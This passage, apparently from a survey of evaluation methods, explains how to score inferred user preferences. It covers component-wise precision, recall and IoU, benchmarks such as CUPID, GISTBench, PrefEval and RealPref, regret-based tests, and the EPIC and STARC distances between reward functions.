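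Jangra and colleagues combined several metrics, including language models, style vectors and counts of shared phrases, and report that the combinations consistently did better than single metrics. One method weights each metric by its accuracy on the test itself, so they treat it as an upper bound.

Training on human judgements helped models select relevant user attributes much more than it helped them predict people's ratings of responses. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small Qwen model to decide which user attributes are relevant to a prompt. The share of its selections that people also considered relevant rose from 27 to 61 percent. They then trained models to predict how people would rate personalized responses. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only about 0.3, no better than for the strongest untrained judges.

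## Scoring component by component

Comparing the inferred and true preferences one component at a time separates what a system missed from what it wrongly added, which a single similarity grade can't do. Let $T$ be the set of true components and $I$ the set of inferred ones. Then $T \cap I$ contains the components in both sets, and $T \cup I$ contains those in at least one. The vertical bars below count the members of a set.

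$$P = \frac{|T \cap I|}{|I|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T \cap I|}{|T|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap I|}{|T \cup I|}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of inferred components that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of true components that the system found. They work like BERTScore's precision and recall, but count whole components instead of averaging over tokens. IoU stands for intersection over union.

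PLUME's user for news articles wants a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands and the style of a children's book. If a system infers that the user wants a simile, ampersands and emojis, two of the three inferred components match the user's preferences. The first row of the table gives the scores for this inference, and the other rows give the scores for different inferences.

| Inferred components | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
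|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simile, ampersands, emojis | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| Simile, ampersands | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All four, plus emojis | 4/5 | 1 | 8/9 | 4/5 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nearest-match accuracy could be 1 in every row, since it only requires that no other preference set in the benchmark is closer.

F1 and IoU each combine the two errors again. An IoU of 1/2 could mean the system found two of four components and added nothing, or found all four and added four wrong ones. The two measures always rank descriptions in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$, so reporting both adds little for a single description.

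### Fixed labels: PICK UP

Matching is easiest when preferences come from a fixed list. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used such a list in PICK UP, the grid game from the PREDICT paper. Each user likes one colour and one shape, dislikes one colour and one shape, and is neutral about the rest. The system isn't told that there are four components, but it has to write each one as a label such as "likes yellow". A program can then compare the labels exactly.

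In the output test, a path-finding program turns the inferred labels into a walk that collects the objects the user supposedly likes and avoids the others. Each attribute of a collected object adds 1 to the return if the user actually likes it and subtracts 1 if the user dislikes it. Because the program follows the labels exactly, a low return can't result from a model's failure to follow instructions, as it can on PLUME.

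The results are averages over five runs and ten users, with five demonstrations per user. The base version of PREDICT infers the labels in one step. The full version revises them up to three times per demonstration and drops labels that the user's other demonstrations don't support.

| System | IoU | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No-preference baseline | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| PREDICT, base version | 0.41 | 1.22 |
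| PREDICT without the check against other walks | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| PREDICT, full version | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 2.06 |

The full version beat the base version on both measures, but each difference is only slightly larger than one standard deviation between runs.

The full version's IoU was only 0.49, but it closed 69 percent of the gap between the baseline's return and the oracle's. One likely reason is that some wrong labels are harmless. If a user is neutral about green and the system infers "likes green", the walk picks up some green objects that earn nothing for their colour. If the user dislikes red and the system infers "likes red", the walk loses a point for every red object it picks up. IoU doesn't distinguish these errors. If the system infers either label in place of "dislikes red" and gets the other three labels right, the IoU is 3/5.

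The effect of the check against other walks is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The check is supposed to remove wrong labels, which should raise precision, but it may also remove correct ones and lower recall. IoU rose only from 0.48 to 0.49, so the check may have done very little, or a gain in precision may have nearly cancelled out a loss in recall. Separate figures for precision and recall would have settled this, but the paper reports only IoU.

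### Free text: CUPID

Most inferred preferences are free text, so scoring them requires deciding which components match. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this problem, with preferences that depend on context. In its example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods in a paper with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods in a paper with Dr. Park, who favours them.

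#### Building and checking the histories

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 252 fictional people, each with eight context factors, such as a colleague, a tool or a place, and a preference tied to each. GPT-4o then played each person in conversations with an AI assistant. It opened with a request that named the context factor, hinted at what was wrong with each answer, and stopped once an answer deserved 10 out of 10. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, so that the user would have to give more feedback.

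Each of the 756 test cases has eight past conversations and a new request. Two of the past conversations share the new request's context and preference. In a third of the cases, two other conversations involve a similar context but a conflicting preference, as with Dr. Chen and Dr. Park. In another third, the user used to have a conflicting preference in the same context but has changed their mind.

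Kim and colleagues recruited 252 people to check the histories, with two people on each task. The annotators saw one component of a preference at a time, beside user messages that GPT-4o had picked out, and marked whether the messages expressed or hinted at that component. They also checked that the new request didn't give the preference away and rated how realistic it was, giving an average of 4.08 out of 5. The researchers then revised about 9 percent of the cases by hand.

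This check shows that the conversations contain the evidence. It doesn't show that a person could work out the preference from all eight conversations, because the annotators already knew what to look for. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports a more direct check of its own benchmark. Human testers answered 200 questions about preferences that users had only implied, and their accuracy was high, although the questions were multiple-choice or true/false.

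#### The score

The system under test describes the preference it expects the user to have for the new request. GPT-4o then splits both the inferred description $\hat{p}$ and the true preference $p$ into checklists of at most four yes/no questions. The checklist for a true preference in CUPID has 2.90 questions on average. For example, one CUPID preference is for every step to be split into "micro-steps" with checkpoints throughout, which could become one question about the micro-steps and another about the checkpoints.

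For each item $q$, GPT-4o decides whether the other preference covers it fully ($m = 1$), partially ($m = 0.5$) or not at all ($m = 0$). With $Q_{\hat{p}}$ as the inferred checklist and $Q_p$ as the true one,

$$P = \frac{1}{|Q_{\hat{p}}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{\hat{p}}} m(q, p), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{q \in Q_p} m(q, \hat{p}).$$

Half credit is reasonable for inferences that are too general, but it makes the average ambiguous. A system can get a recall of 0.5 by finding half the components exactly or by describing all of them too generally.

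#### Results

The table shows precision, recall and F1 in percent. "Relevant only" is the F1 when the model received only the past conversations that shared the current preference. The last two columns are GPT-4o's grades, from 1 to 10, for how well the model's response satisfied the true preference. For the final column, the model received the true preference.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, relevant only | Response | Response, preference given |
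|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 71.4 | 6.47 | 9.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.9 | 56.9 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 5.78 | 9.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.8 | 53.7 | 44.4 | 66.8 | 6.54 | 9.43 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
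| o3-mini | 33.6 | 47.9 | 39.5 | 57.1 | 6.76 | 9.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.8 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 67.7 | 6.14 | 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.93 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.76 | 7.36 |

No model exceeded 50 percent precision or 65 percent recall. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

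Removing the irrelevant conversations raised F1 by 18 to 30 points, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising the context. PRELUDE's accuracy score also combines this skill with preference inference. But even with only relevant conversations, the best precision was 69.6 percent, so every model still added things the user hadn't asked for.

Kim and colleagues also read 50 inferences with an F1 below 20 percent from each of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 took the preference from the wrong context in 86 percent of its cases and Llama did so in 40 percent. Half of Llama's failures only restated the request or common sense. Vague inferences made up only 2 percent of DeepSeek-R1's cases and 6 percent of Llama's. Vagueness is probably more common overall than in this sample, because half credit would keep many vague inferences above the 20 percent cutoff.

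Across the ten models, average F1 and average response grade correlated at 0.764. Kim and colleagues conclude that the inference task can stand in for the costlier response task. That seems reasonable for a rough ranking, but there are exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth on inference and eighth on responses, while o3-mini ranked seventh and third. The models also wrote their responses directly from the past conversations, not from the descriptions that GPT-4o had graded. The correlation therefore shows that models good at one task tend to be good at the other, but not that a more accurate description leads to a better response for the same user.

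A model that can list a user's preferences correctly may still apply them in the wrong place. In *BenchPreS* (2026), all ten models could list every preference stored in their memory, but some often misjudged whether a preference suited the task and the recipient.

### What counts as the complete list

CUPID's designers know every true component because they assigned them. Real behaviour has no such list, so recall depends on what is used instead. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) has models infer users' interests from records of what they watched, liked and skipped. These are interests in topics rather than preferences about how to do a task, but the scoring works the same way.

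The model being tested must cite evidence for every interest it infers. After a language model removes irrelevant citations, an interest counts as verified if, for example, the remaining evidence includes at least two deliberate actions (such as likes) or three long views, and not too many skips. The tested model's prompt includes these thresholds.

Each interest then goes into one of 325 categories, because near-duplicates would otherwise inflate the score. A model that lists "LeBron James", "NBA Draft Picks" and "Lakers Trade Rumors" gets credit once, for basketball. Precision is the verified share of the model's categories, with partial credit if only some interests in a category pass. Recall divides the same numerator by the number of categories verified for that user from any tested model's output.

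On the benchmark's main dataset, GPT-5 had a precision of 67.8 percent and a recall of 53.5 percent, DeepSeek-R1 had 82.4 and 43.9, and Claude 4.6 had 50.0 and 49.1. Precision was higher than recall for all eleven models, and Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is missing interests rather than inventing them.

The formulas weaken that conclusion. Since the numerators are equal, precision exceeds recall for a user whenever the model names fewer categories than the whole group of models verified. That is likely with eleven models in the group, however good each one is. In a test with seven of them, 41 percent of the verified categories came from a single model. Adding another model to the group can lower recall but cannot raise it, and the paper warns against comparing recall between runs with different models.

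The paper also has a more independent list, taken from a survey in which 593 users reported their own interests. The table shows results, in percent, for four of the eight models tested on these users.

| Model | Precision, survey | Recall, survey | Precision, behaviour | Recall, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 57.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
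| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.1 | 66.1 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 32.7 |

Seven of the eight models had higher precision than recall when scored against the behavioural list, but five of the eight had higher recall when scored against the users' own answers. So whether models mostly miss interests or mostly invent them depends on the list used to score them. The two approaches ranked the models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.67, although the behavioural score in that comparison also included how specific the interests were.

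### How finely to split a preference

The number of components in a preference depends partly on how the benchmark divides it. If a system finds three of a PLUME user's four components and misses "write in the style of a tweet", its recall is 3/4. If the benchmark had split that component into hashtags, emojis and short sentences, the same inference would have a recall of 3/6.

A language model makes this choice in CUPID, and its checklists can contain overlapping items. One checklist in the annotator instructions has a question about whether a text balances established interpretations with speculative ideas, and another about whether it clearly distinguishes them. A system that overlooks the contrast between the two would probably lose credit twice.

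The four-item limit also affects precision. If a system infers ten preferences, GPT-4o has to merge them or leave some out, so precision depends on which ones remain. The limit doesn't affect recall, because GPT-4o compares the true checklist with the whole inferred description.

A related problem arises when several inferred components correspond to one true component, as when PROSE broke the tweet style into emojis, hashtags and tone. Under one-to-one matching, at most one of these could count as correct. CUPID's method avoids this by comparing each item with the other preference as a whole, so all of them could get credit for precision while the tweet style gets half credit for recall. But precision and recall are then based on different matches, and there is no obvious equivalent of IoU.

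### Components that matter more than others

All the formulas above weight every component equally, but a user may hardly notice a missing simile and object strongly to a children's-book style in a letter to their bank. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) allows for such differences with two kinds of check. A judge grades how well an output uses relevant preferences and matches the user's voice. An output fails outright if it mentions a topic the user has rejected or relies on an outdated preference.

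In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) drew preferences from the real conversations of two knowledge workers, split each preference into one to three components, and graded how fully an answer satisfied each component. An answer gets 0 if a component is absent or contradicted, 1 if the effect is cosmetic, and 2 if the preference changes the answer's reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery. These scores measure output quality, but in one condition the model first had to condense an earlier conversation into a preference and then apply it to a new task. The average score was higher in that condition than with no preference, rising from 0.79 to 1.23 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 0.62 to 0.73 for Qwen-Max and from 0.47 to 0.66 for GPT-4o.

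The share of answers with fabricated evidence also rose, from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. If a user wants claims backed by specific sources, a model may invent sources, and a checklist of that user's preferences could still give the answer full marks. Yang and Liu therefore had a judge check separately for severe failures, without seeing the preferences.

A rubric can also list types of error but obscure them by combining them into one grade. In *HyperTrace*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare inferred profiles with what real users had written about themselves in a survey. The judge considered coverage, contradictions, specificity and overall consistency, and gave one grade from 0 to 5. Three methods averaged 3.91, 3.94 and 4.19. The highest-scoring method's profiles may have left out less or contradicted the users less, but the averages don't show which.

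### Who decides that two components match

People often disagree about what counts as a match. Kim and colleagues had three annotators judge whether a preference covered each item on a checklist. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.467, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o's alpha with the annotators' majority verdict was 0.769, over 762 items. That comparison left out items on which all three annotators gave different answers, so it somewhat overstates GPT-4o's agreement with people.

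Using GPT-4o for every match is also expensive. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses it as both judge and simulated user, and gives the cost as the reason for testing only a few models and topics. For CUPID, Kim and colleagues trained a smaller model, PrefMatcher-7B, on 4,224 matching examples from their GPT-4o pipeline. It replaces only the matching step, so another model still has to split the preferences into checklists.

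PrefMatcher's alpha with the human majority was 0.748, nearly as high as GPT-4o's. When it rescored the ten models on CUPID, their order stayed the same and no overall F1 changed by more than 1.4 points. The correlation between its averages and GPT-4o's was 0.997. PrefMatcher is therefore a good substitute for GPT-4o, but since it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, it probably makes many of the same mistakes.

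The wording of a checklist can also favour one system. Yang and Liu rewrote some of their criteria after finding that they favoured answers from models that had the preference in their prompt. Two people then graded 30 answers and, after discussing their standards, reached a kappa of 0.72 on preference components. They agreed less with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to give lower scores than they did.

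*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) relies less on a benchmark's designers to write the checklist. It trains a model to write a rubric from a user's past texts, and rewards rubrics that distinguish the user's own responses from close imitations. The rubric could include standards the user never stated. But it is itself an inference about the user's preferences, so any component it omits would go unchecked in every system it is used to score.

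## Tests on later choices and behaviour

A component-by-component score still depends on how someone words and divides a preference. Another kind of test avoids this by checking whether the system can predict the user's next choices or make good ones on their behalf, as it should if it has worked out their preferences. An inferred preference such as "Use ampersands for conjunctions" then gets full credit if it leads to the same texts as the true component. These tests also work for reward functions and for systems that never write a description.

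These tests can miss errors because different inferences often lead to the same choice. They reveal a partly wrong inference only if they include a choice that the error would change.

### A partly wrong ranking

Suppose a user likes summaries in bullet points, accepts plain paragraphs and dislikes a question-and-answer format. The true values of these formats are (2, 1, 0). A system watches the user and infers (2, 0, 1), which gets the favourite right but swaps the other two.

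A common test, held-out choice accuracy, keeps some of the user's choices out of the demonstrations and counts how many of them the inference predicts. The system scores 100 percent if the test covers only which of the three formats the user likes best, but gets two out of three if it covers each pair of formats once.

Regret measures what the user loses when the system chooses for them. Let $M$ be the set of formats on offer, $u$ the true values and $\hat{u}$ the inferred ones. The system picks the format $\hat{x}$ with the highest inferred value, and

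$$\text{regret}(M) = \max_{x \in M} u(x) - u(\hat{x}).$$

| Formats on offer | User's best | System's pick | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Bullet points | Bullet points | 0 |
| Bullet points, paragraph | Bullet points | Bullet points | 0 |
| Bullet points, questions and answers | Bullet points | Bullet points | 0 |
| Paragraph, questions and answers | Paragraph | Questions and answers | 1 |

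The user loses nothing from the mistake when bullet points are available, but loses 1 every time in a messaging app that can't display them.

A test can easily miss such a case by chance. If one choice in twenty is between a paragraph and questions and answers, a test of 20 random choices has about a 36 percent chance of including none of them, and the system would then get a perfect score. Inconsistent users also make the error harder to detect. If this user picked the paragraph over questions and answers only 80 percent of the time, the correct ranking would predict 93 percent of pairwise choices and the wrong one 73 percent, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 33.

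Finer scoring can reveal more than a pass/fail test, but only where behaviour differs. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, compared systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing software or playing text adventures. When the score was simply success or failure, about 75 percent of comparisons between two systems were ties. With measures that also included when each system reached each stage of the task, about 35 percent were ties. These weren't tests of preferences, but a pass/fail test of an inferred preference discards information in the same way. When bullet points are an option, though, the right and wrong rankings above produce the same summary, so no measure of the summary could tell them apart.

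Test cases are therefore more useful when plausible inferences disagree on them. For the student who chose Brown University over Penn State, a useful case would be a college with small classes and a name late in the alphabet. Another choice in which every inference favours Brown would not help tell the inferences apart.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Reward functions learned from demonstrations have the same problem. If the user always had all three formats to choose from and always chose bullet points, the values (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (9, 0, 0) all fit perfectly, however many such demonstrations there are.

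Some of the differences between such functions matter later, as the messaging app shows. Others never do. Doubling every value leaves every choice the same. In tasks with several steps, there is also potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The shaping works like a deposit. Whatever the system gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving, and over a long run everything cancels except a term that depends on the starting state. No plan gains an advantage over another.

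A measure of how wrong an inferred reward function is should ignore these harmless differences. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary distance between the values doesn't ignore them. In the format example, the inferred values (20, 10, 0) would lead to perfect choices but are about 20.1 from the true values, while the partly wrong values (2, 0, 1) are only about 1.4 away.

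The usual alternative is to train a system on the inferred reward function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can make a correct inference look bad, because training can fail even when the inferred rewards are right. It can also make a wrong inference look good. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns the order A, C, B. Its behaviour looks faultless until A is unavailable and it chooses C over B. Training also often takes a lot of compute.

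### EPIC: comparing reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that needs no training. It is "equivalent-policy invariant" because the distance is zero between reward functions that differ only by scaling and potential shaping, which always have the same best policies (rules for choosing actions).

The first step removes the effect of shaping. For a reward function $R$, a move from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ gets the adjusted reward

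$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions. Any shaping that raises or lowers the first term changes the average in the opposite direction, so the two cancel. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards of the two functions over a chosen collection of moves, the coverage distribution:

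$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones.

For a single choice between formats, the first step only subtracts the average value, which is 1 in both cases. The true values become (1, 0, −1) and the inferred ones (1, −1, 0). With equal weight on each format,

$$\rho = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot 0}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5, \qquad D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.5}{2}} = 0.5.$$

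So the EPIC distance reflects the partial error even though the system would pick the right format from the full set. A completely reversed ranking has a distance of 1.

However, EPIC doesn't show where the error is. If the system had swapped the top two formats instead and inferred (1, 2, 0), the distance would also be 0.5. With all three formats available, that mistake would lead the system to choose a format worth 1 less to the user than the best one, while the original mistake would still leave the user with the best format.

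EPIC also penalises errors in the relative sizes of the values. The inferred values (2, 1.9, 0) rank the formats correctly but are about 0.24 away from the user's true values. Such errors can matter when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an unreliable template might produce bullet points 60 percent of the time and questions and answers otherwise. It is worth 1.2 to the user, more than a plain paragraph. The system would also value the template at 1.2, but would choose the paragraph, which it overvalues at 1.9.

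The coverage distribution has a similar role to a test set. In the original example, the distance would be 1 if the distribution left out bullet points, and about 0.32 if nearly all the weight were on bullet points and the other two formats shared the rest equally. The error never disappears completely, which is an improvement on regret for a single set of options, but the score still depends on what the tester expects to happen. In experiments, Gleave and colleagues found EPIC less sensitive to the choice of distribution than two simpler distances. They recommend covering all plausible moves.

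#### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let $\pi_A^*$ be the best policy for the true reward function $R_A$, $\pi_B^*$ the best policy for the inferred one $R_B$, and $G$ the expected total reward according to $R_A$. Then

$$G(\pi_A^*) - G(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B),$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true rewards. $K$ is large when the policies often make moves to which the coverage distribution gives little weight.

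Unlike the result of a test run, the bound holds in environments the tester has never tried, but it is a very loose estimate of actual losses. For the three formats, $K$ is 3 and the right-hand side is at least 30, although the user can lose no more than 2 from any choice between them. The bound mainly shows that regret must approach zero as the distance does.

A large distance can still go with zero regret, as when bullet points are always available. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance between reward functions could rule this out for every environment. If the next state were random regardless of what the system did, all policies would do equally well, and even a completely wrong reward function would cause no regret.

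Researchers can compare an inferred reward function with the true one only if they know the true one. For real tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models trained by different methods or on different data, and trusting models more when a large group of them agree. But the methods may agree only because they share a mistake, as language-model judges may.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

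Skalse and colleagues, whose authors include Gleave, find three faults with EPIC.

The first is that its bound covers only the best policy for each reward function. Real systems often end up with something less than the best, so Skalse and colleagues want a bound for every pair of policies. In the format example, always writing questions and answers has an inferred value of 1, the same as alternating between bullet points and paragraphs. The true values of these two policies are 0 and 1.5. An assistant that hadn't found the best policy could therefore switch from alternating formats to always writing questions and answers with no loss in inferred value, and the user would lose 1.5 of a possible 2. The best policy for the inferred values is still to use bullet points, and the user loses nothing under that policy.

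Second, EPIC ignores how likely each outcome of an action is. Suppose pressing a button has two equally likely results. One reward function gives 1 for the first result and 0 for the second, while another gives 0.5 for either. The average reward is the same, so the two functions rank all policies identically. EPIC can still assign them a nonzero distance, because its first step removes only shaping.

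The third fault concerns how Gleave's team measured regret. Skalse and colleagues argue that this measure misses what matters in practice, and they show that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances designed to avoid these problems. Each one first replaces a reward function with a standard version, the same for all functions that differ only by shaping or by how they spread a reward over an action's possible outcomes. It then divides by the overall size, so that scaling doesn't matter, and measures the distance between the results. One way to get the standard version is

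$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the environment's actual outcomes and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward a fixed policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$.

A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that some pair of policies would produce substantial regret. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both guarantees must agree with theirs up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. In their experiments, STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC did. But two STARC distances can agree up to constant factors and still rank two partly wrong reward functions differently, so the proof doesn't establish which reward function is better.

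The drawback of STARC is that it requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. If the button's odds changed, the two reward functions above would no longer be equivalent, and EPIC would correctly treat them as different. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on moves unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that takes the environment into account, but Skalse and colleagues note that it provides no bound on regret.

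These distances can't be applied directly to a written preference description, because it assigns no numbers. A rough equivalent would be to grade the same varied set of texts twice, as in PPCM, once against the inferred components and once against the true ones, and correlate the two sets of grades. Two descriptions with different wording but the same effect would then score as nearly identical. The grades would still depend on the judge and the choice of texts.

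### PrefEval: knowing a preference and using it

Tests for language models usually offer fewer guarantees but use more realistic tasks. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which places a user's preference early in a conversation and asks a related question at the end. For example, a user who dislikes jazz might later ask what to do in New Orleans. A generic answer would probably include jazz clubs, so an answer that leaves them out is some evidence that the model took the preference into account.

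The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question. Each preference appears in three forms, making 3,000 pairs in all.

- The user states the preference in one sentence.
- The assistant offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them.
- The preference comes up in a single sentence during a conversation of four to eight turns that is mainly about something else.

Only the second form has much in common with learning from demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even in this form, the user's choice doesn't identify the preference with complete certainty. The first form requires no inference, since the model only has to remember the preference and apply it without being reminded.

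The researchers insert up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated real conversations between the preference and the question. In the generation task, the model writes a free answer. In the classification task, it chooses from four options, one that fits the preference and three that conflict with it.

The table gives the percentage of acceptable free-form answers to restaurant questions after the user had stated the preference outright. "Reminder" means the prompt also included a one-sentence request to consider the earlier discussion.

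| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

The models date from 2024, so the effect of the reminder is more informative than the scores themselves. The reminder didn't tell Gemini what the preference was, yet it raised accuracy after 10 turns from 7 to 91 percent. The model could evidently find and apply the preference but hadn't done so without the reminder. After 300 turns, where Gemini scored 9 percent, the reminder made no such difference, so the model had probably lost track of the preference instead.

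#### Sorting the failures

PrefEval tries to separate such causes by having Claude 3 Sonnet make four yes/no checks on each answer: whether it violates the preference, acknowledges a preference, invents one, and is helpful. An answer that violates the preference counts as inconsistent if it first acknowledges the right preference, and as unaware if it acknowledges none. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of Sonnet's evaluations by hand and found errors in 5 percent.

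The inconsistent answers show that the model had identified the user's preference but failed to act on it. The "unaware" category is too broad. Without a reminder, it was the main type of failure, but many of those models did well once reminded, so they must have been able to recognise the preference. Prompts that drew attention to preferences also led some models to invent preferences the user didn't have.

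Successes are even less informative. An answer that never mentions the preference still passes if it is helpful and doesn't violate it. A model that happened to recommend a walking tour of New Orleans would pass even if it hadn't detected the user's preference about jazz. The questions make such accidental passes unlikely but not impossible.

#### Free answers and multiple choice

Models did far better when they chose from given options than when they wrote their own answers. At about 3,000 tokens, without a reminder, most models fell below 10 percent in the generation task, while the six models in the classification task scored between 42 and 74 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent in the classification task.

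Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks and suggest using the cheaper classification task in place of the other. They calculated the correlation across six models, five prompting methods and twelve conversation lengths, averaging each score over 20 topics. Longer conversations lower both scores, and that alone would produce a good part of the correlation. Like the correlation between inference and responses on CUPID, this one supports only rough comparisons, in this case between models or prompts.

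### RealPref: finding the right option by elimination

*Towards Natural Personalization* investigates another reason a multiple-choice score can be too high. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences, and tests each preference with a question in multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended formats.

In one example, a user finds routine gym workouts dull and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing at community events. When the user asks for ways to stay active, the model can choose between community dances, gym classes, a daily home programme and a weightlifting schedule. The last three are all structured exercise, so a model can answer correctly by picking the odd one out, without using any information about the user.

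The researchers tested how often Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could choose correctly when given the options without the conversation. It did so 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. In the true-or-false version, which asks about one option at a time, it was correct 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Models can often find the right option without the user's history. They probably do this by eliminating the other options, since their advantage nearly disappears when there is nothing to compare. But the true-or-false result isn't conclusive. A model that always answers "yes" because every option seems reasonable also scores 50 percent, even if it would rate the correct option slightly higher in a direct comparison.

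The blind score changes how to interpret other scores. Suppose a model with access to the conversation gets 75 percent on these multiple-choice questions. That is two thirds of the way from the 25 percent expected from guessing to a perfect score, but only 43 percent of the way from the blind score. PrefEval's questions also have one suitable option and three that violate the preference. Five of the six models in its 3,000-token test scored between 42 and 59 percent, so it would be useful to know how they would have scored without the conversation.

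The true-or-false questions give models more opportunity to show that they have inferred a preference. In repeated runs on 30 percent of the benchmark, with users revealing their preferences gradually over several conversations, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9 percent.

#### Partial credit for open answers

For open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4 grades each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it, and general quality. Across 100 answers, its grades correlated with human grades at 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the criterion.

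The awareness scale comes closest to scoring the inference, but it doesn't distinguish a partly correct inference from a wrong one, because an answer gets 2 if the preference it mentions is "incomplete or incorrect". Grades 3 to 5 all require a correctly stated preference and differ in how well the answer uses it. The scale also assumes that a model aware of a preference will mention it, so an answer that makes the right recommendation without mentioning the preference gets 1.

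The alignment scale has more levels, but they are based on what the answer recommends. If the user prefers one option to another, an answer gets at least 4 for suggesting only the preferred option, 3 for suggesting both, and 1 for suggesting only the other. A model that inferred the preference perfectly but suggested both for variety would therefore get 3.

Open answers also got worse as users became less direct, but the cause is hard to identify. In one test, Qwen3-235B received the five most relevant turns of the conversation history. Its awareness grade averaged 4.45 when the user had stated the preference outright and 3.70 when the preference emerged from experiences over several conversations. With Mem0, a system that extracts and stores facts about the user, the averages were 4.48 and 4.29. The smaller drop with Mem0 suggests that retrieval was part of the problem. But GPT-5 mini extracted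 the facts for Mem0, so it may also have inferred some of the preferences.

#### Preferences the user never expressed

RealPref gives every user three further preferences that never come up in conversation but follow from others that do. For example, one user avoids fine dining, likes quirky hotels and enjoys unconventional makeup, and the model is expected to infer that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters.

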